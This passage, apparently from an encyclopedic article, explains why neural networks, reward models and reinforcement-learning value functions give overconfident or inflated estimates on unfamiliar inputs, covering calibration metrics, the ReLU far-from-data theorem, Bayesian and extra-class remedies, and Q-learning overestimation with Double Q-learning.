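# Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs in learned value functions, and what language models can tell about their own ignorance

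## Value functions, confidence and calibration

Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is the tendency of a trained neural network to give a definite answer when its training provided no basis for one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained function still returns an output for an input unlike any of those examples. This matters a good deal for networks that estimate how good something is, because a program usually picks the option with the highest estimate. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail in a related way when they produce fluent wrong answers, and researchers have tried to find out whether these models contain any usable sign of their own ignorance.

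### Scoring a position

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in a state. Board games are the simplest case because the only reward comes at the end of the game.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its network takes in a board position s and returns a probability for each possible move and a number v. This number estimates the expected result of the game from that position, E[z | s], where z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The program plays games to the end and adjusts the network's parameters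 to reduce the squared error (z − v)².

Squared error pulls the estimate towards the average result. Suppose the same position comes up in ten games, of which the program wins six, draws three and loses one. The total error is 6(1 − v)² + 3v² + (1 + v)², which is smallest at v = 0.5, the mean of the ten results. In practice most middlegame positions come up once or never, so the network has to carry over what it learned from positions that look similar. That is the reason for using a network instead of a table of positions, and it is also where the trouble starts. (The value depends on the player as well as the board: a stronger player would finish the same position with a better average.)

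One common method trains a value function on the results of finished games. The other, bootstrapping, trains it on targets that include its own estimates of later states, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

AlphaZero's search examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and favoured moves that led to high values of v, but it had no measure of how reliable each value was. A value of 0 could mean a dead draw, a position that either side wins half the time, or a position so unlike the training games that the number is close to arbitrary. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes a game network with separate outputs for win, draw and loss, which can distinguish the first two cases. Such a network still has no output for unfamiliarity, and it may well assign a 90% probability to a draw in a position unlike anything in training.

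Calling a value network "confident" means that the surrounding program acts on the network's number as if it were known. The network itself doesn't output any measure of confidence.

### Reward models as value functions for text

A reward model is a network trained on human or machine preferences to score a language model's answers. The recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the classic one. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimises

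−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers.

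This resembles the chess case, with the text written so far as the position and the next word as the move. The reward arrives at the end, when the reward model scores the complete answer, so the value of a half-written answer is its expected final score. OpenAI's value function, which estimates this score, started as a copy of the reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) argues that a well-trained reward model's output partway through an answer should itself equal the expected final score, given whoever or whatever is writing the rest.

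Ordinary training does not make a reward model's intermediate scores match the expected final score, because it corrects only the score at the end of the text. Nikulkov had reward models built on seven language models pick the better of two answers after seeing only the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 84% to 94% when the same models saw complete answers. He then added two terms to the training loss, which pull each intermediate score towards the final score and towards the next one. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, with the best results on the largest models, but the intermediate scores still matched the true expectation only approximately.

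The standard models' halfway scores are a small example of the general problem. Training had never corrected the models' outputs at those points in the text, yet each model produced an ordinary-looking score at every one, and the scores were mostly nearly useless.

### Chance, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier sorts inputs into categories and, unlike a value network, returns a probability for each category. Anyone with enough labelled cases can check those probabilities. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a system that reads eye scans: if it gives a set of scans an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of those patients should have the disease. One can also check a value network's averages, for example by testing whether the outcomes of positions with v = 0.5 average 0.5, but v alone does not indicate how far off it may be on a particular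 position. A reward model falls between the two, because its scores imply a probability that can be checked against human choices, but only when two scores are compared.

Even a checkable probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone about to see a coin flipped and someone who knows no Swahili, asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, may both give each answer a probability of 50%, so the probability alone does not distinguish their situations. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself and more data cannot reduce it. The person guessing at the Swahili word has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be removed by looking in a dictionary.

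Whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance matters when a system can do something other than answer. It can look up a word it doesn't know or hand a scan to a doctor, but no research will help it predict the toss of a fair coin.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two categories overlap when the data contain one measurement per case but separate cleanly when a second is added. Uncertainty that looked irreducible can therefore disappear when the system observes more. Usage also varies. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean uncertainty about the trained parameters, which a larger training set would reduce.

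One popular way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks separately on the same task and measure how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training data, where the data constrain their outputs, and may disagree on other inputs. Rudner and Toner warn that the networks can also all give the same wrong answer, which makes the ensemble look certain.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is rare in or absent from the training data. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and encounters snow in Boston. They also imagine a model that reads handwritten postcodes and is given an image with a squashed bug on it. The model's probabilities for the ten digits must sum to one, so some digit gets the highest probability whatever the image shows. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would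 be high on all such inputs, but there is no clear test for which inputs are out-of-distribution. Engineers who expect snow can collect pictures of it, but inputs that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with.

### Two measures of a confidence score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every confidence level p, so that P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

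The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. To compute it, sort n answers into M bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin B_m, take the share of right answers, acc(B_m), and the mean confidence, conf(B_m). Then

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

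The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random confidence scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

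Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and let three different models attach confidences to them.

| Model | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all six | 0.6 on all four | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 on all six | 0.85 on all four | 0.37 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 on four, 0.4 on two | 0.8 on one, 0.4 on three | 0 | 0.71 |

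Model A is perfectly calibrated, since its 60% answers are right 60% of the time, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.6. Its six right answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, with a gap of 0.05, and its four wrong answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with a gap of 0.85. The weighted average gap is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. However, keeping only the answers above 0.9 would keep every right answer and no wrong ones. Model C does reasonably well at both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. Of its 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 12 and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or about 0.71.

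The two faults are not equally hard to repair. A simple relabelling, in which 0.95 becomes 1 and 0.85 becomes 0, would calibrate model B without touching the model itself. No relabelling can help model A, since all of its answers carry the same number and there is nothing to sort by. A paper that reports only a low ECE has therefore left open whether the model can pick out its own mistakes, and a paper that reports only a high AUROC has left open whether its "95%" deserves to be taken at face value. (Ten answers keep the arithmetic short; a real ECE needs far more, or the accuracy within each bin is mostly noise.)

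### What a language model offers to measure

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the answer probability, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is the probability that the model will produce that exact text, which is different from the probability that the answer is true. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, as Rudner and Toner note, but the model's probability is split between them. Before it produces the next token, the network computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. A standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer that turns the last hidden state into a score. Similarly,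 a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the answer is right.

Most chatbots begin as base models, which are trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences (where the reward model is used), and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, whose results a program can verify. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B output George W. Bush's name, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of web page. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B output a two-sentence answer and stopped.

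Post-training also changes what the token probabilities are optimized for. The pretraining loss rewards high probability on the token that came next, and Guo and colleagues restate the standard result that such a loss is lowest, on average, only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Preference training rewards answers that score well, regardless of whether the probabilities stay accurate. But post-training gives researchers two more behaviors to observe in an assistant. Stated confidence is the confidence the model reports in words or numbers when asked, and abstention is declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know".

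We can ask three questions of any system, whether it is a chess program or a language model. Do its outputs or hidden states contain a signal that it lacks knowledge, meaning something that differs between familiar and unfamiliar cases? Is that signal accurate, as measured by calibration or AUROC, and does it stay accurate on out-of-distribution inputs? Does the signal govern what the system says or does? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For example, the value networks in an ensemble can give very different estimates for a move, and the program can still play it because it uses only their average.

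## Why neural networks give definite answers far from their training data

A classifier with a single input, x, shows the problem. Suppose it sorts cases into two categories, A and B, by computing a logit, the raw score that a classifier turns into a probability. The logit is 2x − 1, and the probability of A is σ(2x − 1), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward-model formula. Suppose also that all the training inputs lay between 0 and 1, and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated over that range. At x = 1 the logit is 1 and the probability of A is 73%. At x = 5 the logit is 9 and the probability of A is above 99.9%, although no training input was anywhere near 5 and none justified a confidence above 73%.

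The formula reaches 99.9% by continuing a straight line. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, both inside and outside the training range. This extrapolation may be correct. If x were the size of a growth on a scan, for example, a growth five times larger than any in the training set might well be malignant in nearly every case. But the data between 0 and 1 fit equally well with a trend that stops or reverses at 1, and the output looks the same as a 99.9% based on thousands of cases.

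### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep networks with many inputs also give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). For an input t, a ReLU outputs max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

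Each input turns some units on and leaves the others off. A unit that is on copies its input, and a unit that is off contributes nothing, so as long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is an affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V and one entry of a for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions because there are finitely many patterns.

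Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α traces a ray outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Every logit is now a straight line in α, and the class with the steepest line, k*, pulls ahead of the others. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, gives this class a confidence of

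1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k*)),

where the sum runs over the other classes l. Each ⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem allows for convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling. It holds for almost every direction x, the exceptions being directions in which two classes tie for the steepest line. It also requires that no region's V has two identical rows. A case that breaks this condition makes it easier to grasp. Replace the logit 2x − 1 with

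2x − 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

This is also a ReLU network. It equals 2x − 1 up to x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2 and stays there, so the probability of A is 50% for every larger x. ReLU networks can therefore represent ignorance everywhere on one side of the data. Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce such a region, and left open how to enforce one.

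Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on trained image classifiers, multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of street numbers and photographs. Pixel values have a maximum, so the scaled noise is no longer a valid image, and the theorem strictly applies only where inputs can grow without limit. However, when they projected the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary classifiers' confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

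Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard fix for miscalibrated classifiers, does not stop confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. Halving the logit in the one-input example only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.99% from x = 5 to x = 9.5.

### Architectures outside the theorem

The theorem applies to a family of architectures, and other classifiers can behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits do too, and the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and described getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

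Layer normalization also prevents the limit, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input, so the logits computed from them stay bounded. Batch normalization gives no such protection, because it takes its scale from the training data. Most language models use layer normalization or a close variant, and their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which nobody can multiply by a thousand. The ReLU theorem is therefore not an explanation of why chatbots are overconfident. (A bounded logit can still be large enough for a confidence of 99.9%.)

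Extending the argument to other activation functions by intuition is also risky. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though the GELU, a smooth substitute for the ReLU, grows linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other. This is presumably because the network contains some units that grow in one direction and some that grow in the other.

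### Straight lines in regression

The output of a value network is a single number, which need not approach any limit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this case. For any direction v, they proved that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t grows,

so that each further step of length h changes the prediction by the same amount. The slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction.

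A ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it has a finite number of regions. Xu and colleagues show that its gap from linearity shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range, so most of the curvature ended at the edge of the data. The proof assumes an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps on squared error, but the experiments showed the same pattern across various depths and widths.

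The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. If a network learned x² between −1 and 1 and continued along the tangent at x = 1, it would predict 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

When the true function is linear, the networks can extrapolate it correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one input fixed in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel without desert", so the network's slope in that direction is a by-product of training.

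Some value networks squeeze their output into a fixed range. If the value before squeezing changes linearly far from the training data, the output ends up near one end of that range, which on AlphaZero's scale would mean a certain win or a certain loss. The value can rise or fall, so linear extrapolation alone does not explain why value functions tend to overestimate.

### Drift towards the average

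On real images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something close to the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, and the constant was close to the best guess available to a network that ignores its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i).

For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each category in the training data. For a network trained on squared error, it is the mean of the training targets.

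To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to distinguish each test set from the training set. It scores 0.5 if it cannot distinguish them and 1 if it does so perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the original networks' outputs were to the constant, across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The single text dataset is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only misclassified product reviews, and a classifier's probabilities tend to be less extreme on its errors anyway. Some of the networks predicted a spread as well as a mean, and the spread widened on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs do not all simply shrink towards zero.

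The proposed explanation is that, after training, the later layers respond strongly only to features that point in a few directions, the ones that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input point largely in other directions, so each successive layer's weights shrink them further. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks output when a late layer receives only zeros, and the result closely matched the best constant, meaning the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data.

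They also proved part of this for simplified ReLU networks with two classes and inputs of length at most 1. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, training pushes each weight matrix towards rank one, so it responds to only one direction. Inputs whose features have almost no component along that direction get outputs near zero. The proof doesn't establish that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the measured feature sizes support that hypothesis.

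The tendency of a network's outputs to drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than normal images and outputs further from the constant. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

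### How both results can hold

The simplified network in Kang and colleagues' proof shows how the two results fit together. Apart from a possible constant b in the last layer it has no bias terms, so multiplying the input by α multiplies everything before that constant by α:

output(αx) = α·f(x) + b.

Suppose b = 0, a familiar input has f(x) = 10, and an unfamiliar input of the same length has f(x) = 0.1. The unfamiliar input gets a probability of about 52%, which is suitably uncertain. Scaling that input up by a factor of 100 raises its logit to 10 and its probability above 99.99%. Kang and colleagues keep α fixed and find that f(x) shrinks as the kind of input changes. Hein and colleagues instead fix the input's direction and let α grow, so any nonzero f(x) eventually produces high confidence.

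Photographs and board positions are inputs with bounded values, so the drift towards a constant is probably the better description of most practical cases. But it is only a tendency, and it does not mark a value function's estimate as unreliable. A chess network that had drifted all the way to the constant would rate a very strange position at the average result of its training games, and the search would use that rating like any other.

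Whether the drift towards a constant prediction leads to caution depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues set up an image task with ten categories in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. They trained one network to predict the reward of every option, which makes it a value function for a single decision. Over the training data, the average reward for naming any given category is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while the reward for abstaining is 0. As they added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these averages and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training targets don't include abstaining, has a constant of 10% for each category, and it almost never abstained.

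### What a training loss can reward

Training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which depends only on the outputs at those examples. The logit 2x − 1 and the bent version that returns to 50% agree everywhere between 0 and 1, so they have the same training loss. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

One way to train a signal of ignorance directly is to have the network output a spread of possible probabilities. For a coin, a narrow spread around 50% would mean good evidence that the coin is fair, and a wide one would mean little evidence either way. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the losses proposed for this purpose. The simplest averages an ordinary loss over the spread. A belief split evenly between 30% and 70% heads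 then has a log loss of 0.78 however the coin lands, while a flat prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the network is penalised for expressing uncertainty. The loss is always lowest when the spread shrinks to a single point at the observed share of heads, regardless of the number of tosses. The paper proves this for all convex losses, which include the log loss and squared error.

The usual fix is to penalize narrow spreads, with a strength λ that the designer chooses. The reported uncertainty depends heavily on λ. In simulations of ten fair coin tosses, λ = 0.00001 gave complete certainty and λ = 10 gave almost complete ignorance. After 100,000 tosses, when hardly any doubt should remain, λ = 10 still left the entropy of the spread at about half its maximum.

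In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any other loss could do better. Two coins illustrate the obstacle. One is certainly fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the fair coin and epistemic for the trick coin, yet a single toss of either comes up heads with probability 50%. The expected loss of a report on one toss depends only on that probability, so the same reports minimise it for both coins, and no loss can single out the honest report for each. For two broad types of loss, in classification and in regression, Bengs et al. show more strongly that honest reporting is not always even among the best options. They acknowledge that the two types do not cover every possible loss.

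We could soon distinguish the two by tossing the same coin several times, but in most training data each input has only one outcome. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner has to start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and that its reported uncertainty will partly reflect that assumption.

These results don't rule out a network that predicts whether a given answer is right. An ordinary loss can train such a network, because each answer is either right or wrong. But as in the one-input example, the loss constrains the predictions only on questions like those in training.

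Another approach is to train a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. This is difficult because the training data normally contain none, and no detector can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if both can fall in the same places. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that every learnable version of the task must meet and proved that learning is impossible in several settings, though they add that the assumptions behind some of these proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that learning becomes possible in several of the cases previously ruled out if the standard for learnability is weakened. Roughly, the stricter standard requires one amount of data to suffice for every case, while the weaker one lets the amount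 depend on the case. This result makes the theory less discouraging, but someone deploying a detector may not know how much data their case needs.

### Remedies with proofs

A network with one fixed set of weights extends one set of straight lines beyond its training data. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over weights compatible with the data and averages their predictions. Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that applying an approximate version of this method to the last layer alone is enough to change the limit that the network's confidence approaches far from the data.

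The one-input classifier shows why. We can replace the slope of 2 with a normal distribution that has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and keep the −1. At a very large x, any positive slope gives near-certainty of A and any negative slope gives near-certainty of B, so the averaged probability of A tends to the probability that the slope is positive, which is 97.7%. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be 84.1%. The same argument works for a deep ReLU network with two classes and a normal distribution over its last-layer weights. Along a ray, the mean and standard deviation of the logit eventually grow in proportion to α, at rates m and s. The probability then tends to Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this limit is below 1 whenever s is above zero.

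However, 97.7% is still far from the 50% that would reflect complete ignorance, and Rashid and colleagues note that Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to reach the ideal confidence far from the data. Confidence would fall to 50% only if the spread of the logit grew faster than its mean. Kristiadi and others built a network with that property in 2021, but Rashid and colleagues, who include Kristiadi, describe its detection of nearby unfamiliar inputs as more of an afterthought. Averaging an ensemble has a similar limit. Far enough from the data, each member is nearly certain of some class, so the average confidence in a class is close to the share of members that picked it, and it approaches 100% if they all picked the same one.

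Rashid and colleagues' own remedy is an extra class that means "none of these". Simply adding such a class and training it on unrelated data does not solve the problem, because the ReLU theorem then applies to the enlarged set of classes and any of them may have the steepest line. Their method, PreLoad, computes the extra logit from the squares of the last-layer features G(x):

z_none(x) = w · G(x)² + b, with every entry of w positive.

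The other logits are linear in G(x). If one of them grows without limit, the features must grow too, and the squared term eventually exceeds it. If none of them does, the extra logit still cannot fall below b, so no other logit can exceed it by an unlimited amount. Either way, the confidence in an ordinary class cannot tend to 1. This guarantee holds for any architecture, but it would still allow a limit of 99.9%. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they proved that "none" becomes the most probable class along almost every ray.

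Both guarantees apply in the limit, but an input can be unfamiliar at a finite distance from the training data. If the one-input classifier has an extra "none" class with logit 0.5x² − 4, that class correctly gets less than 1% at x = 1 and 95% at x = 6. At x = 5, already far outside the training range, class A still gets 62%. For unfamiliar inputs at moderate distances, PreLoad relies on a second training set of out-of-distribution examples, and no theorem covers how well this training generalizes to kinds of input missing from both sets.

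## Why errors in value functions tend to be overestimates

A value network's errors on unfamiliar inputs can go in either direction, and they might roughly cancel if a program used all of the network's estimates equally. But programs that rely on value functions look for the highest estimate, and an estimate that is too high is more likely to be selected than one that is too low. If a program also trains on the estimates it selects, the overestimation spreads to other estimates.

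### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example of bootstrapping. It learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the program knows the reward r and the new state s′, and it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

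The maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only r comes from experience, and the rest of the target is the network's own estimate.

Suppose that s′ offers two actions, both worth 0, and that each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.5, because it is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise. More generally, the maximum is never below the estimate for the best action. If that estimate is right on average and another action's estimate sometimes exceeds it, the maximum is too high on average.

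Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The highest of m random points on an interval lies, on average, m/(m + 1) of the way along it. This interval starts at −ε and has length 2ε, so the highest error averages

2ε · m/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

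The target multiplies this by γ. With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is too high by 0.99 × 9/11 = 0.81.

That is the excess from one backup, which updates an estimate using the estimates for the next state. If those estimates already contain an excess from their own backups, the new target includes 99% of that excess plus another 0.81. The total is 0.81 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), which reaches 7.7 after ten backups and 51 after a hundred. It approaches 0.81/(1 − 0.99) = 81, so errors of at most 1 in each estimate can make a value nearly 81 too high.

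This is a worst case, because it assumes ten equally good actions and new errors at every state. The overestimate falls to zero when one action is so much better than the others that the errors cannot change which one ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz expected the overestimate to be near its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good.

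The excess does harm because it depends on the number of backups between an action and the reward. If it were 81 for every action, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose a path leads to a goal, where the last action is worth 1 and each earlier action should be worth a little less. With five actions to choose from at each step and ε = 0.3, the maximum is 0.2 too high. If γ = 0.9, the action before the last gets a value of 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08, and the one before that gets 0.9 × (1.08 + 0.2) = 1.15. The values now rise with distance from the goal, so they no longer guide a program toward it. This happens whenever γ is above 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83.

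Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot, with five possible movements, to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Their best method failed completely when γ was 0.98. One of the less successful networks often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1.

The highest of several value estimates can be too high even if their errors aren't random or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, that is at least a third. They also fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact values at a few states, with different states for each action. The highest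 of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials passed through every sample but made the overestimates larger, because they were less accurate between samples.

### Double Q-learning

One remedy is to train two value functions on different experience, and to use one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed the target

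r + γ Q′(s′, argmax_a Q(s′, a)),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. The first function, Q, may still pick an action because its estimate happens to be too high. But if the errors of Q′ are independent of those of Q, the value that Q′ gives the chosen action is right on average.

Choosing the action with Q and valuing it with Q′ removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose one action is truly worth 1 and the other 0, and each estimate is again 1 too high or 1 too low. The ordinary maximum averages 1.25, although the better action is worth only 1. With two functions, Q picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the value from Q′ averages 0.75.

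The 2015 paper applied the idea to DQN, a deep network that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games. DQN already computed its targets with an older copy of the network, so van Hasselt and colleagues had the current network choose the action and the older copy evaluate it. DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts, and in two of them its scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. The modified version, Double DQN, gave much more accurate values and raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Since the two versions differed only in the target, this is good evidence that overestimation had been hurting play. Overestimation does not always hurt, since DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly.

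The two networks in Double DQN are far from independent because one is a periodic copy of the other. Immediately after each copy they are identical, and the method reverts to ordinary Q-learning. Even two networks trained separately can share an error if the same actions are missing from both datasets. If both give a worthless action their highest value, say 50, the first network selects that action and the second returns the same overestimate. Double Q-learning corrects the bias from selection, but it adds no information about unfamiliar actions.

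### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program that learns by acting tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers the estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record, such as driving logs or hospital data, and can't correct its estimates this way. The maximum in the target still covers every available action, including those that don't appear in the record. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explains that wrong values for these missing actions produce extrapolation errors, which bootstrapping makes worse.

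Suppose a driving log contains no turns of the wheel beyond 10 degrees in either direction, although the car allows 40, and the learned value continues in a straight line beyond 10 degrees on each side. If the value falls on both sides, its maximum stays within the data, but if it rises on either side, the maximum may well be at 40 degrees. Because the training target uses the maximum, upward extrapolation affects it and downward extrapolation does not, so straight-line extrapolation in arbitrary directions can produce mostly overestimates. The log contains no 40-degree turn that could correct the value. That value also enters the targets for ordinary turns that lead to the same state, so the error spreads to actions that the log does cover.

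Not every absent action is equally risky. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained deep Q functions on a task in which an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 and earns more reward the closer it gets to 10. Errors were generally small inside the convex hull of the data, the region made up of all weighted averages of data points, and just outside it. The networks struggled further out. For idealised, very wide networks, Li and colleagues proved a limit on how much the value of an input can differ from the value at the nearest data point, and this limit loosens with distance. (A loose limit permits large errors but does not prove that they occur.)

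A network may estimate the values of actions absent from the data quite well when they fall in small gaps, which is a reason not to forbid every absent action. Yao and colleagues therefore adjust the values of absent actions towards those of nearby recorded ones. They describe learning values for actions far from the data as an open challenge.

### Runaway values

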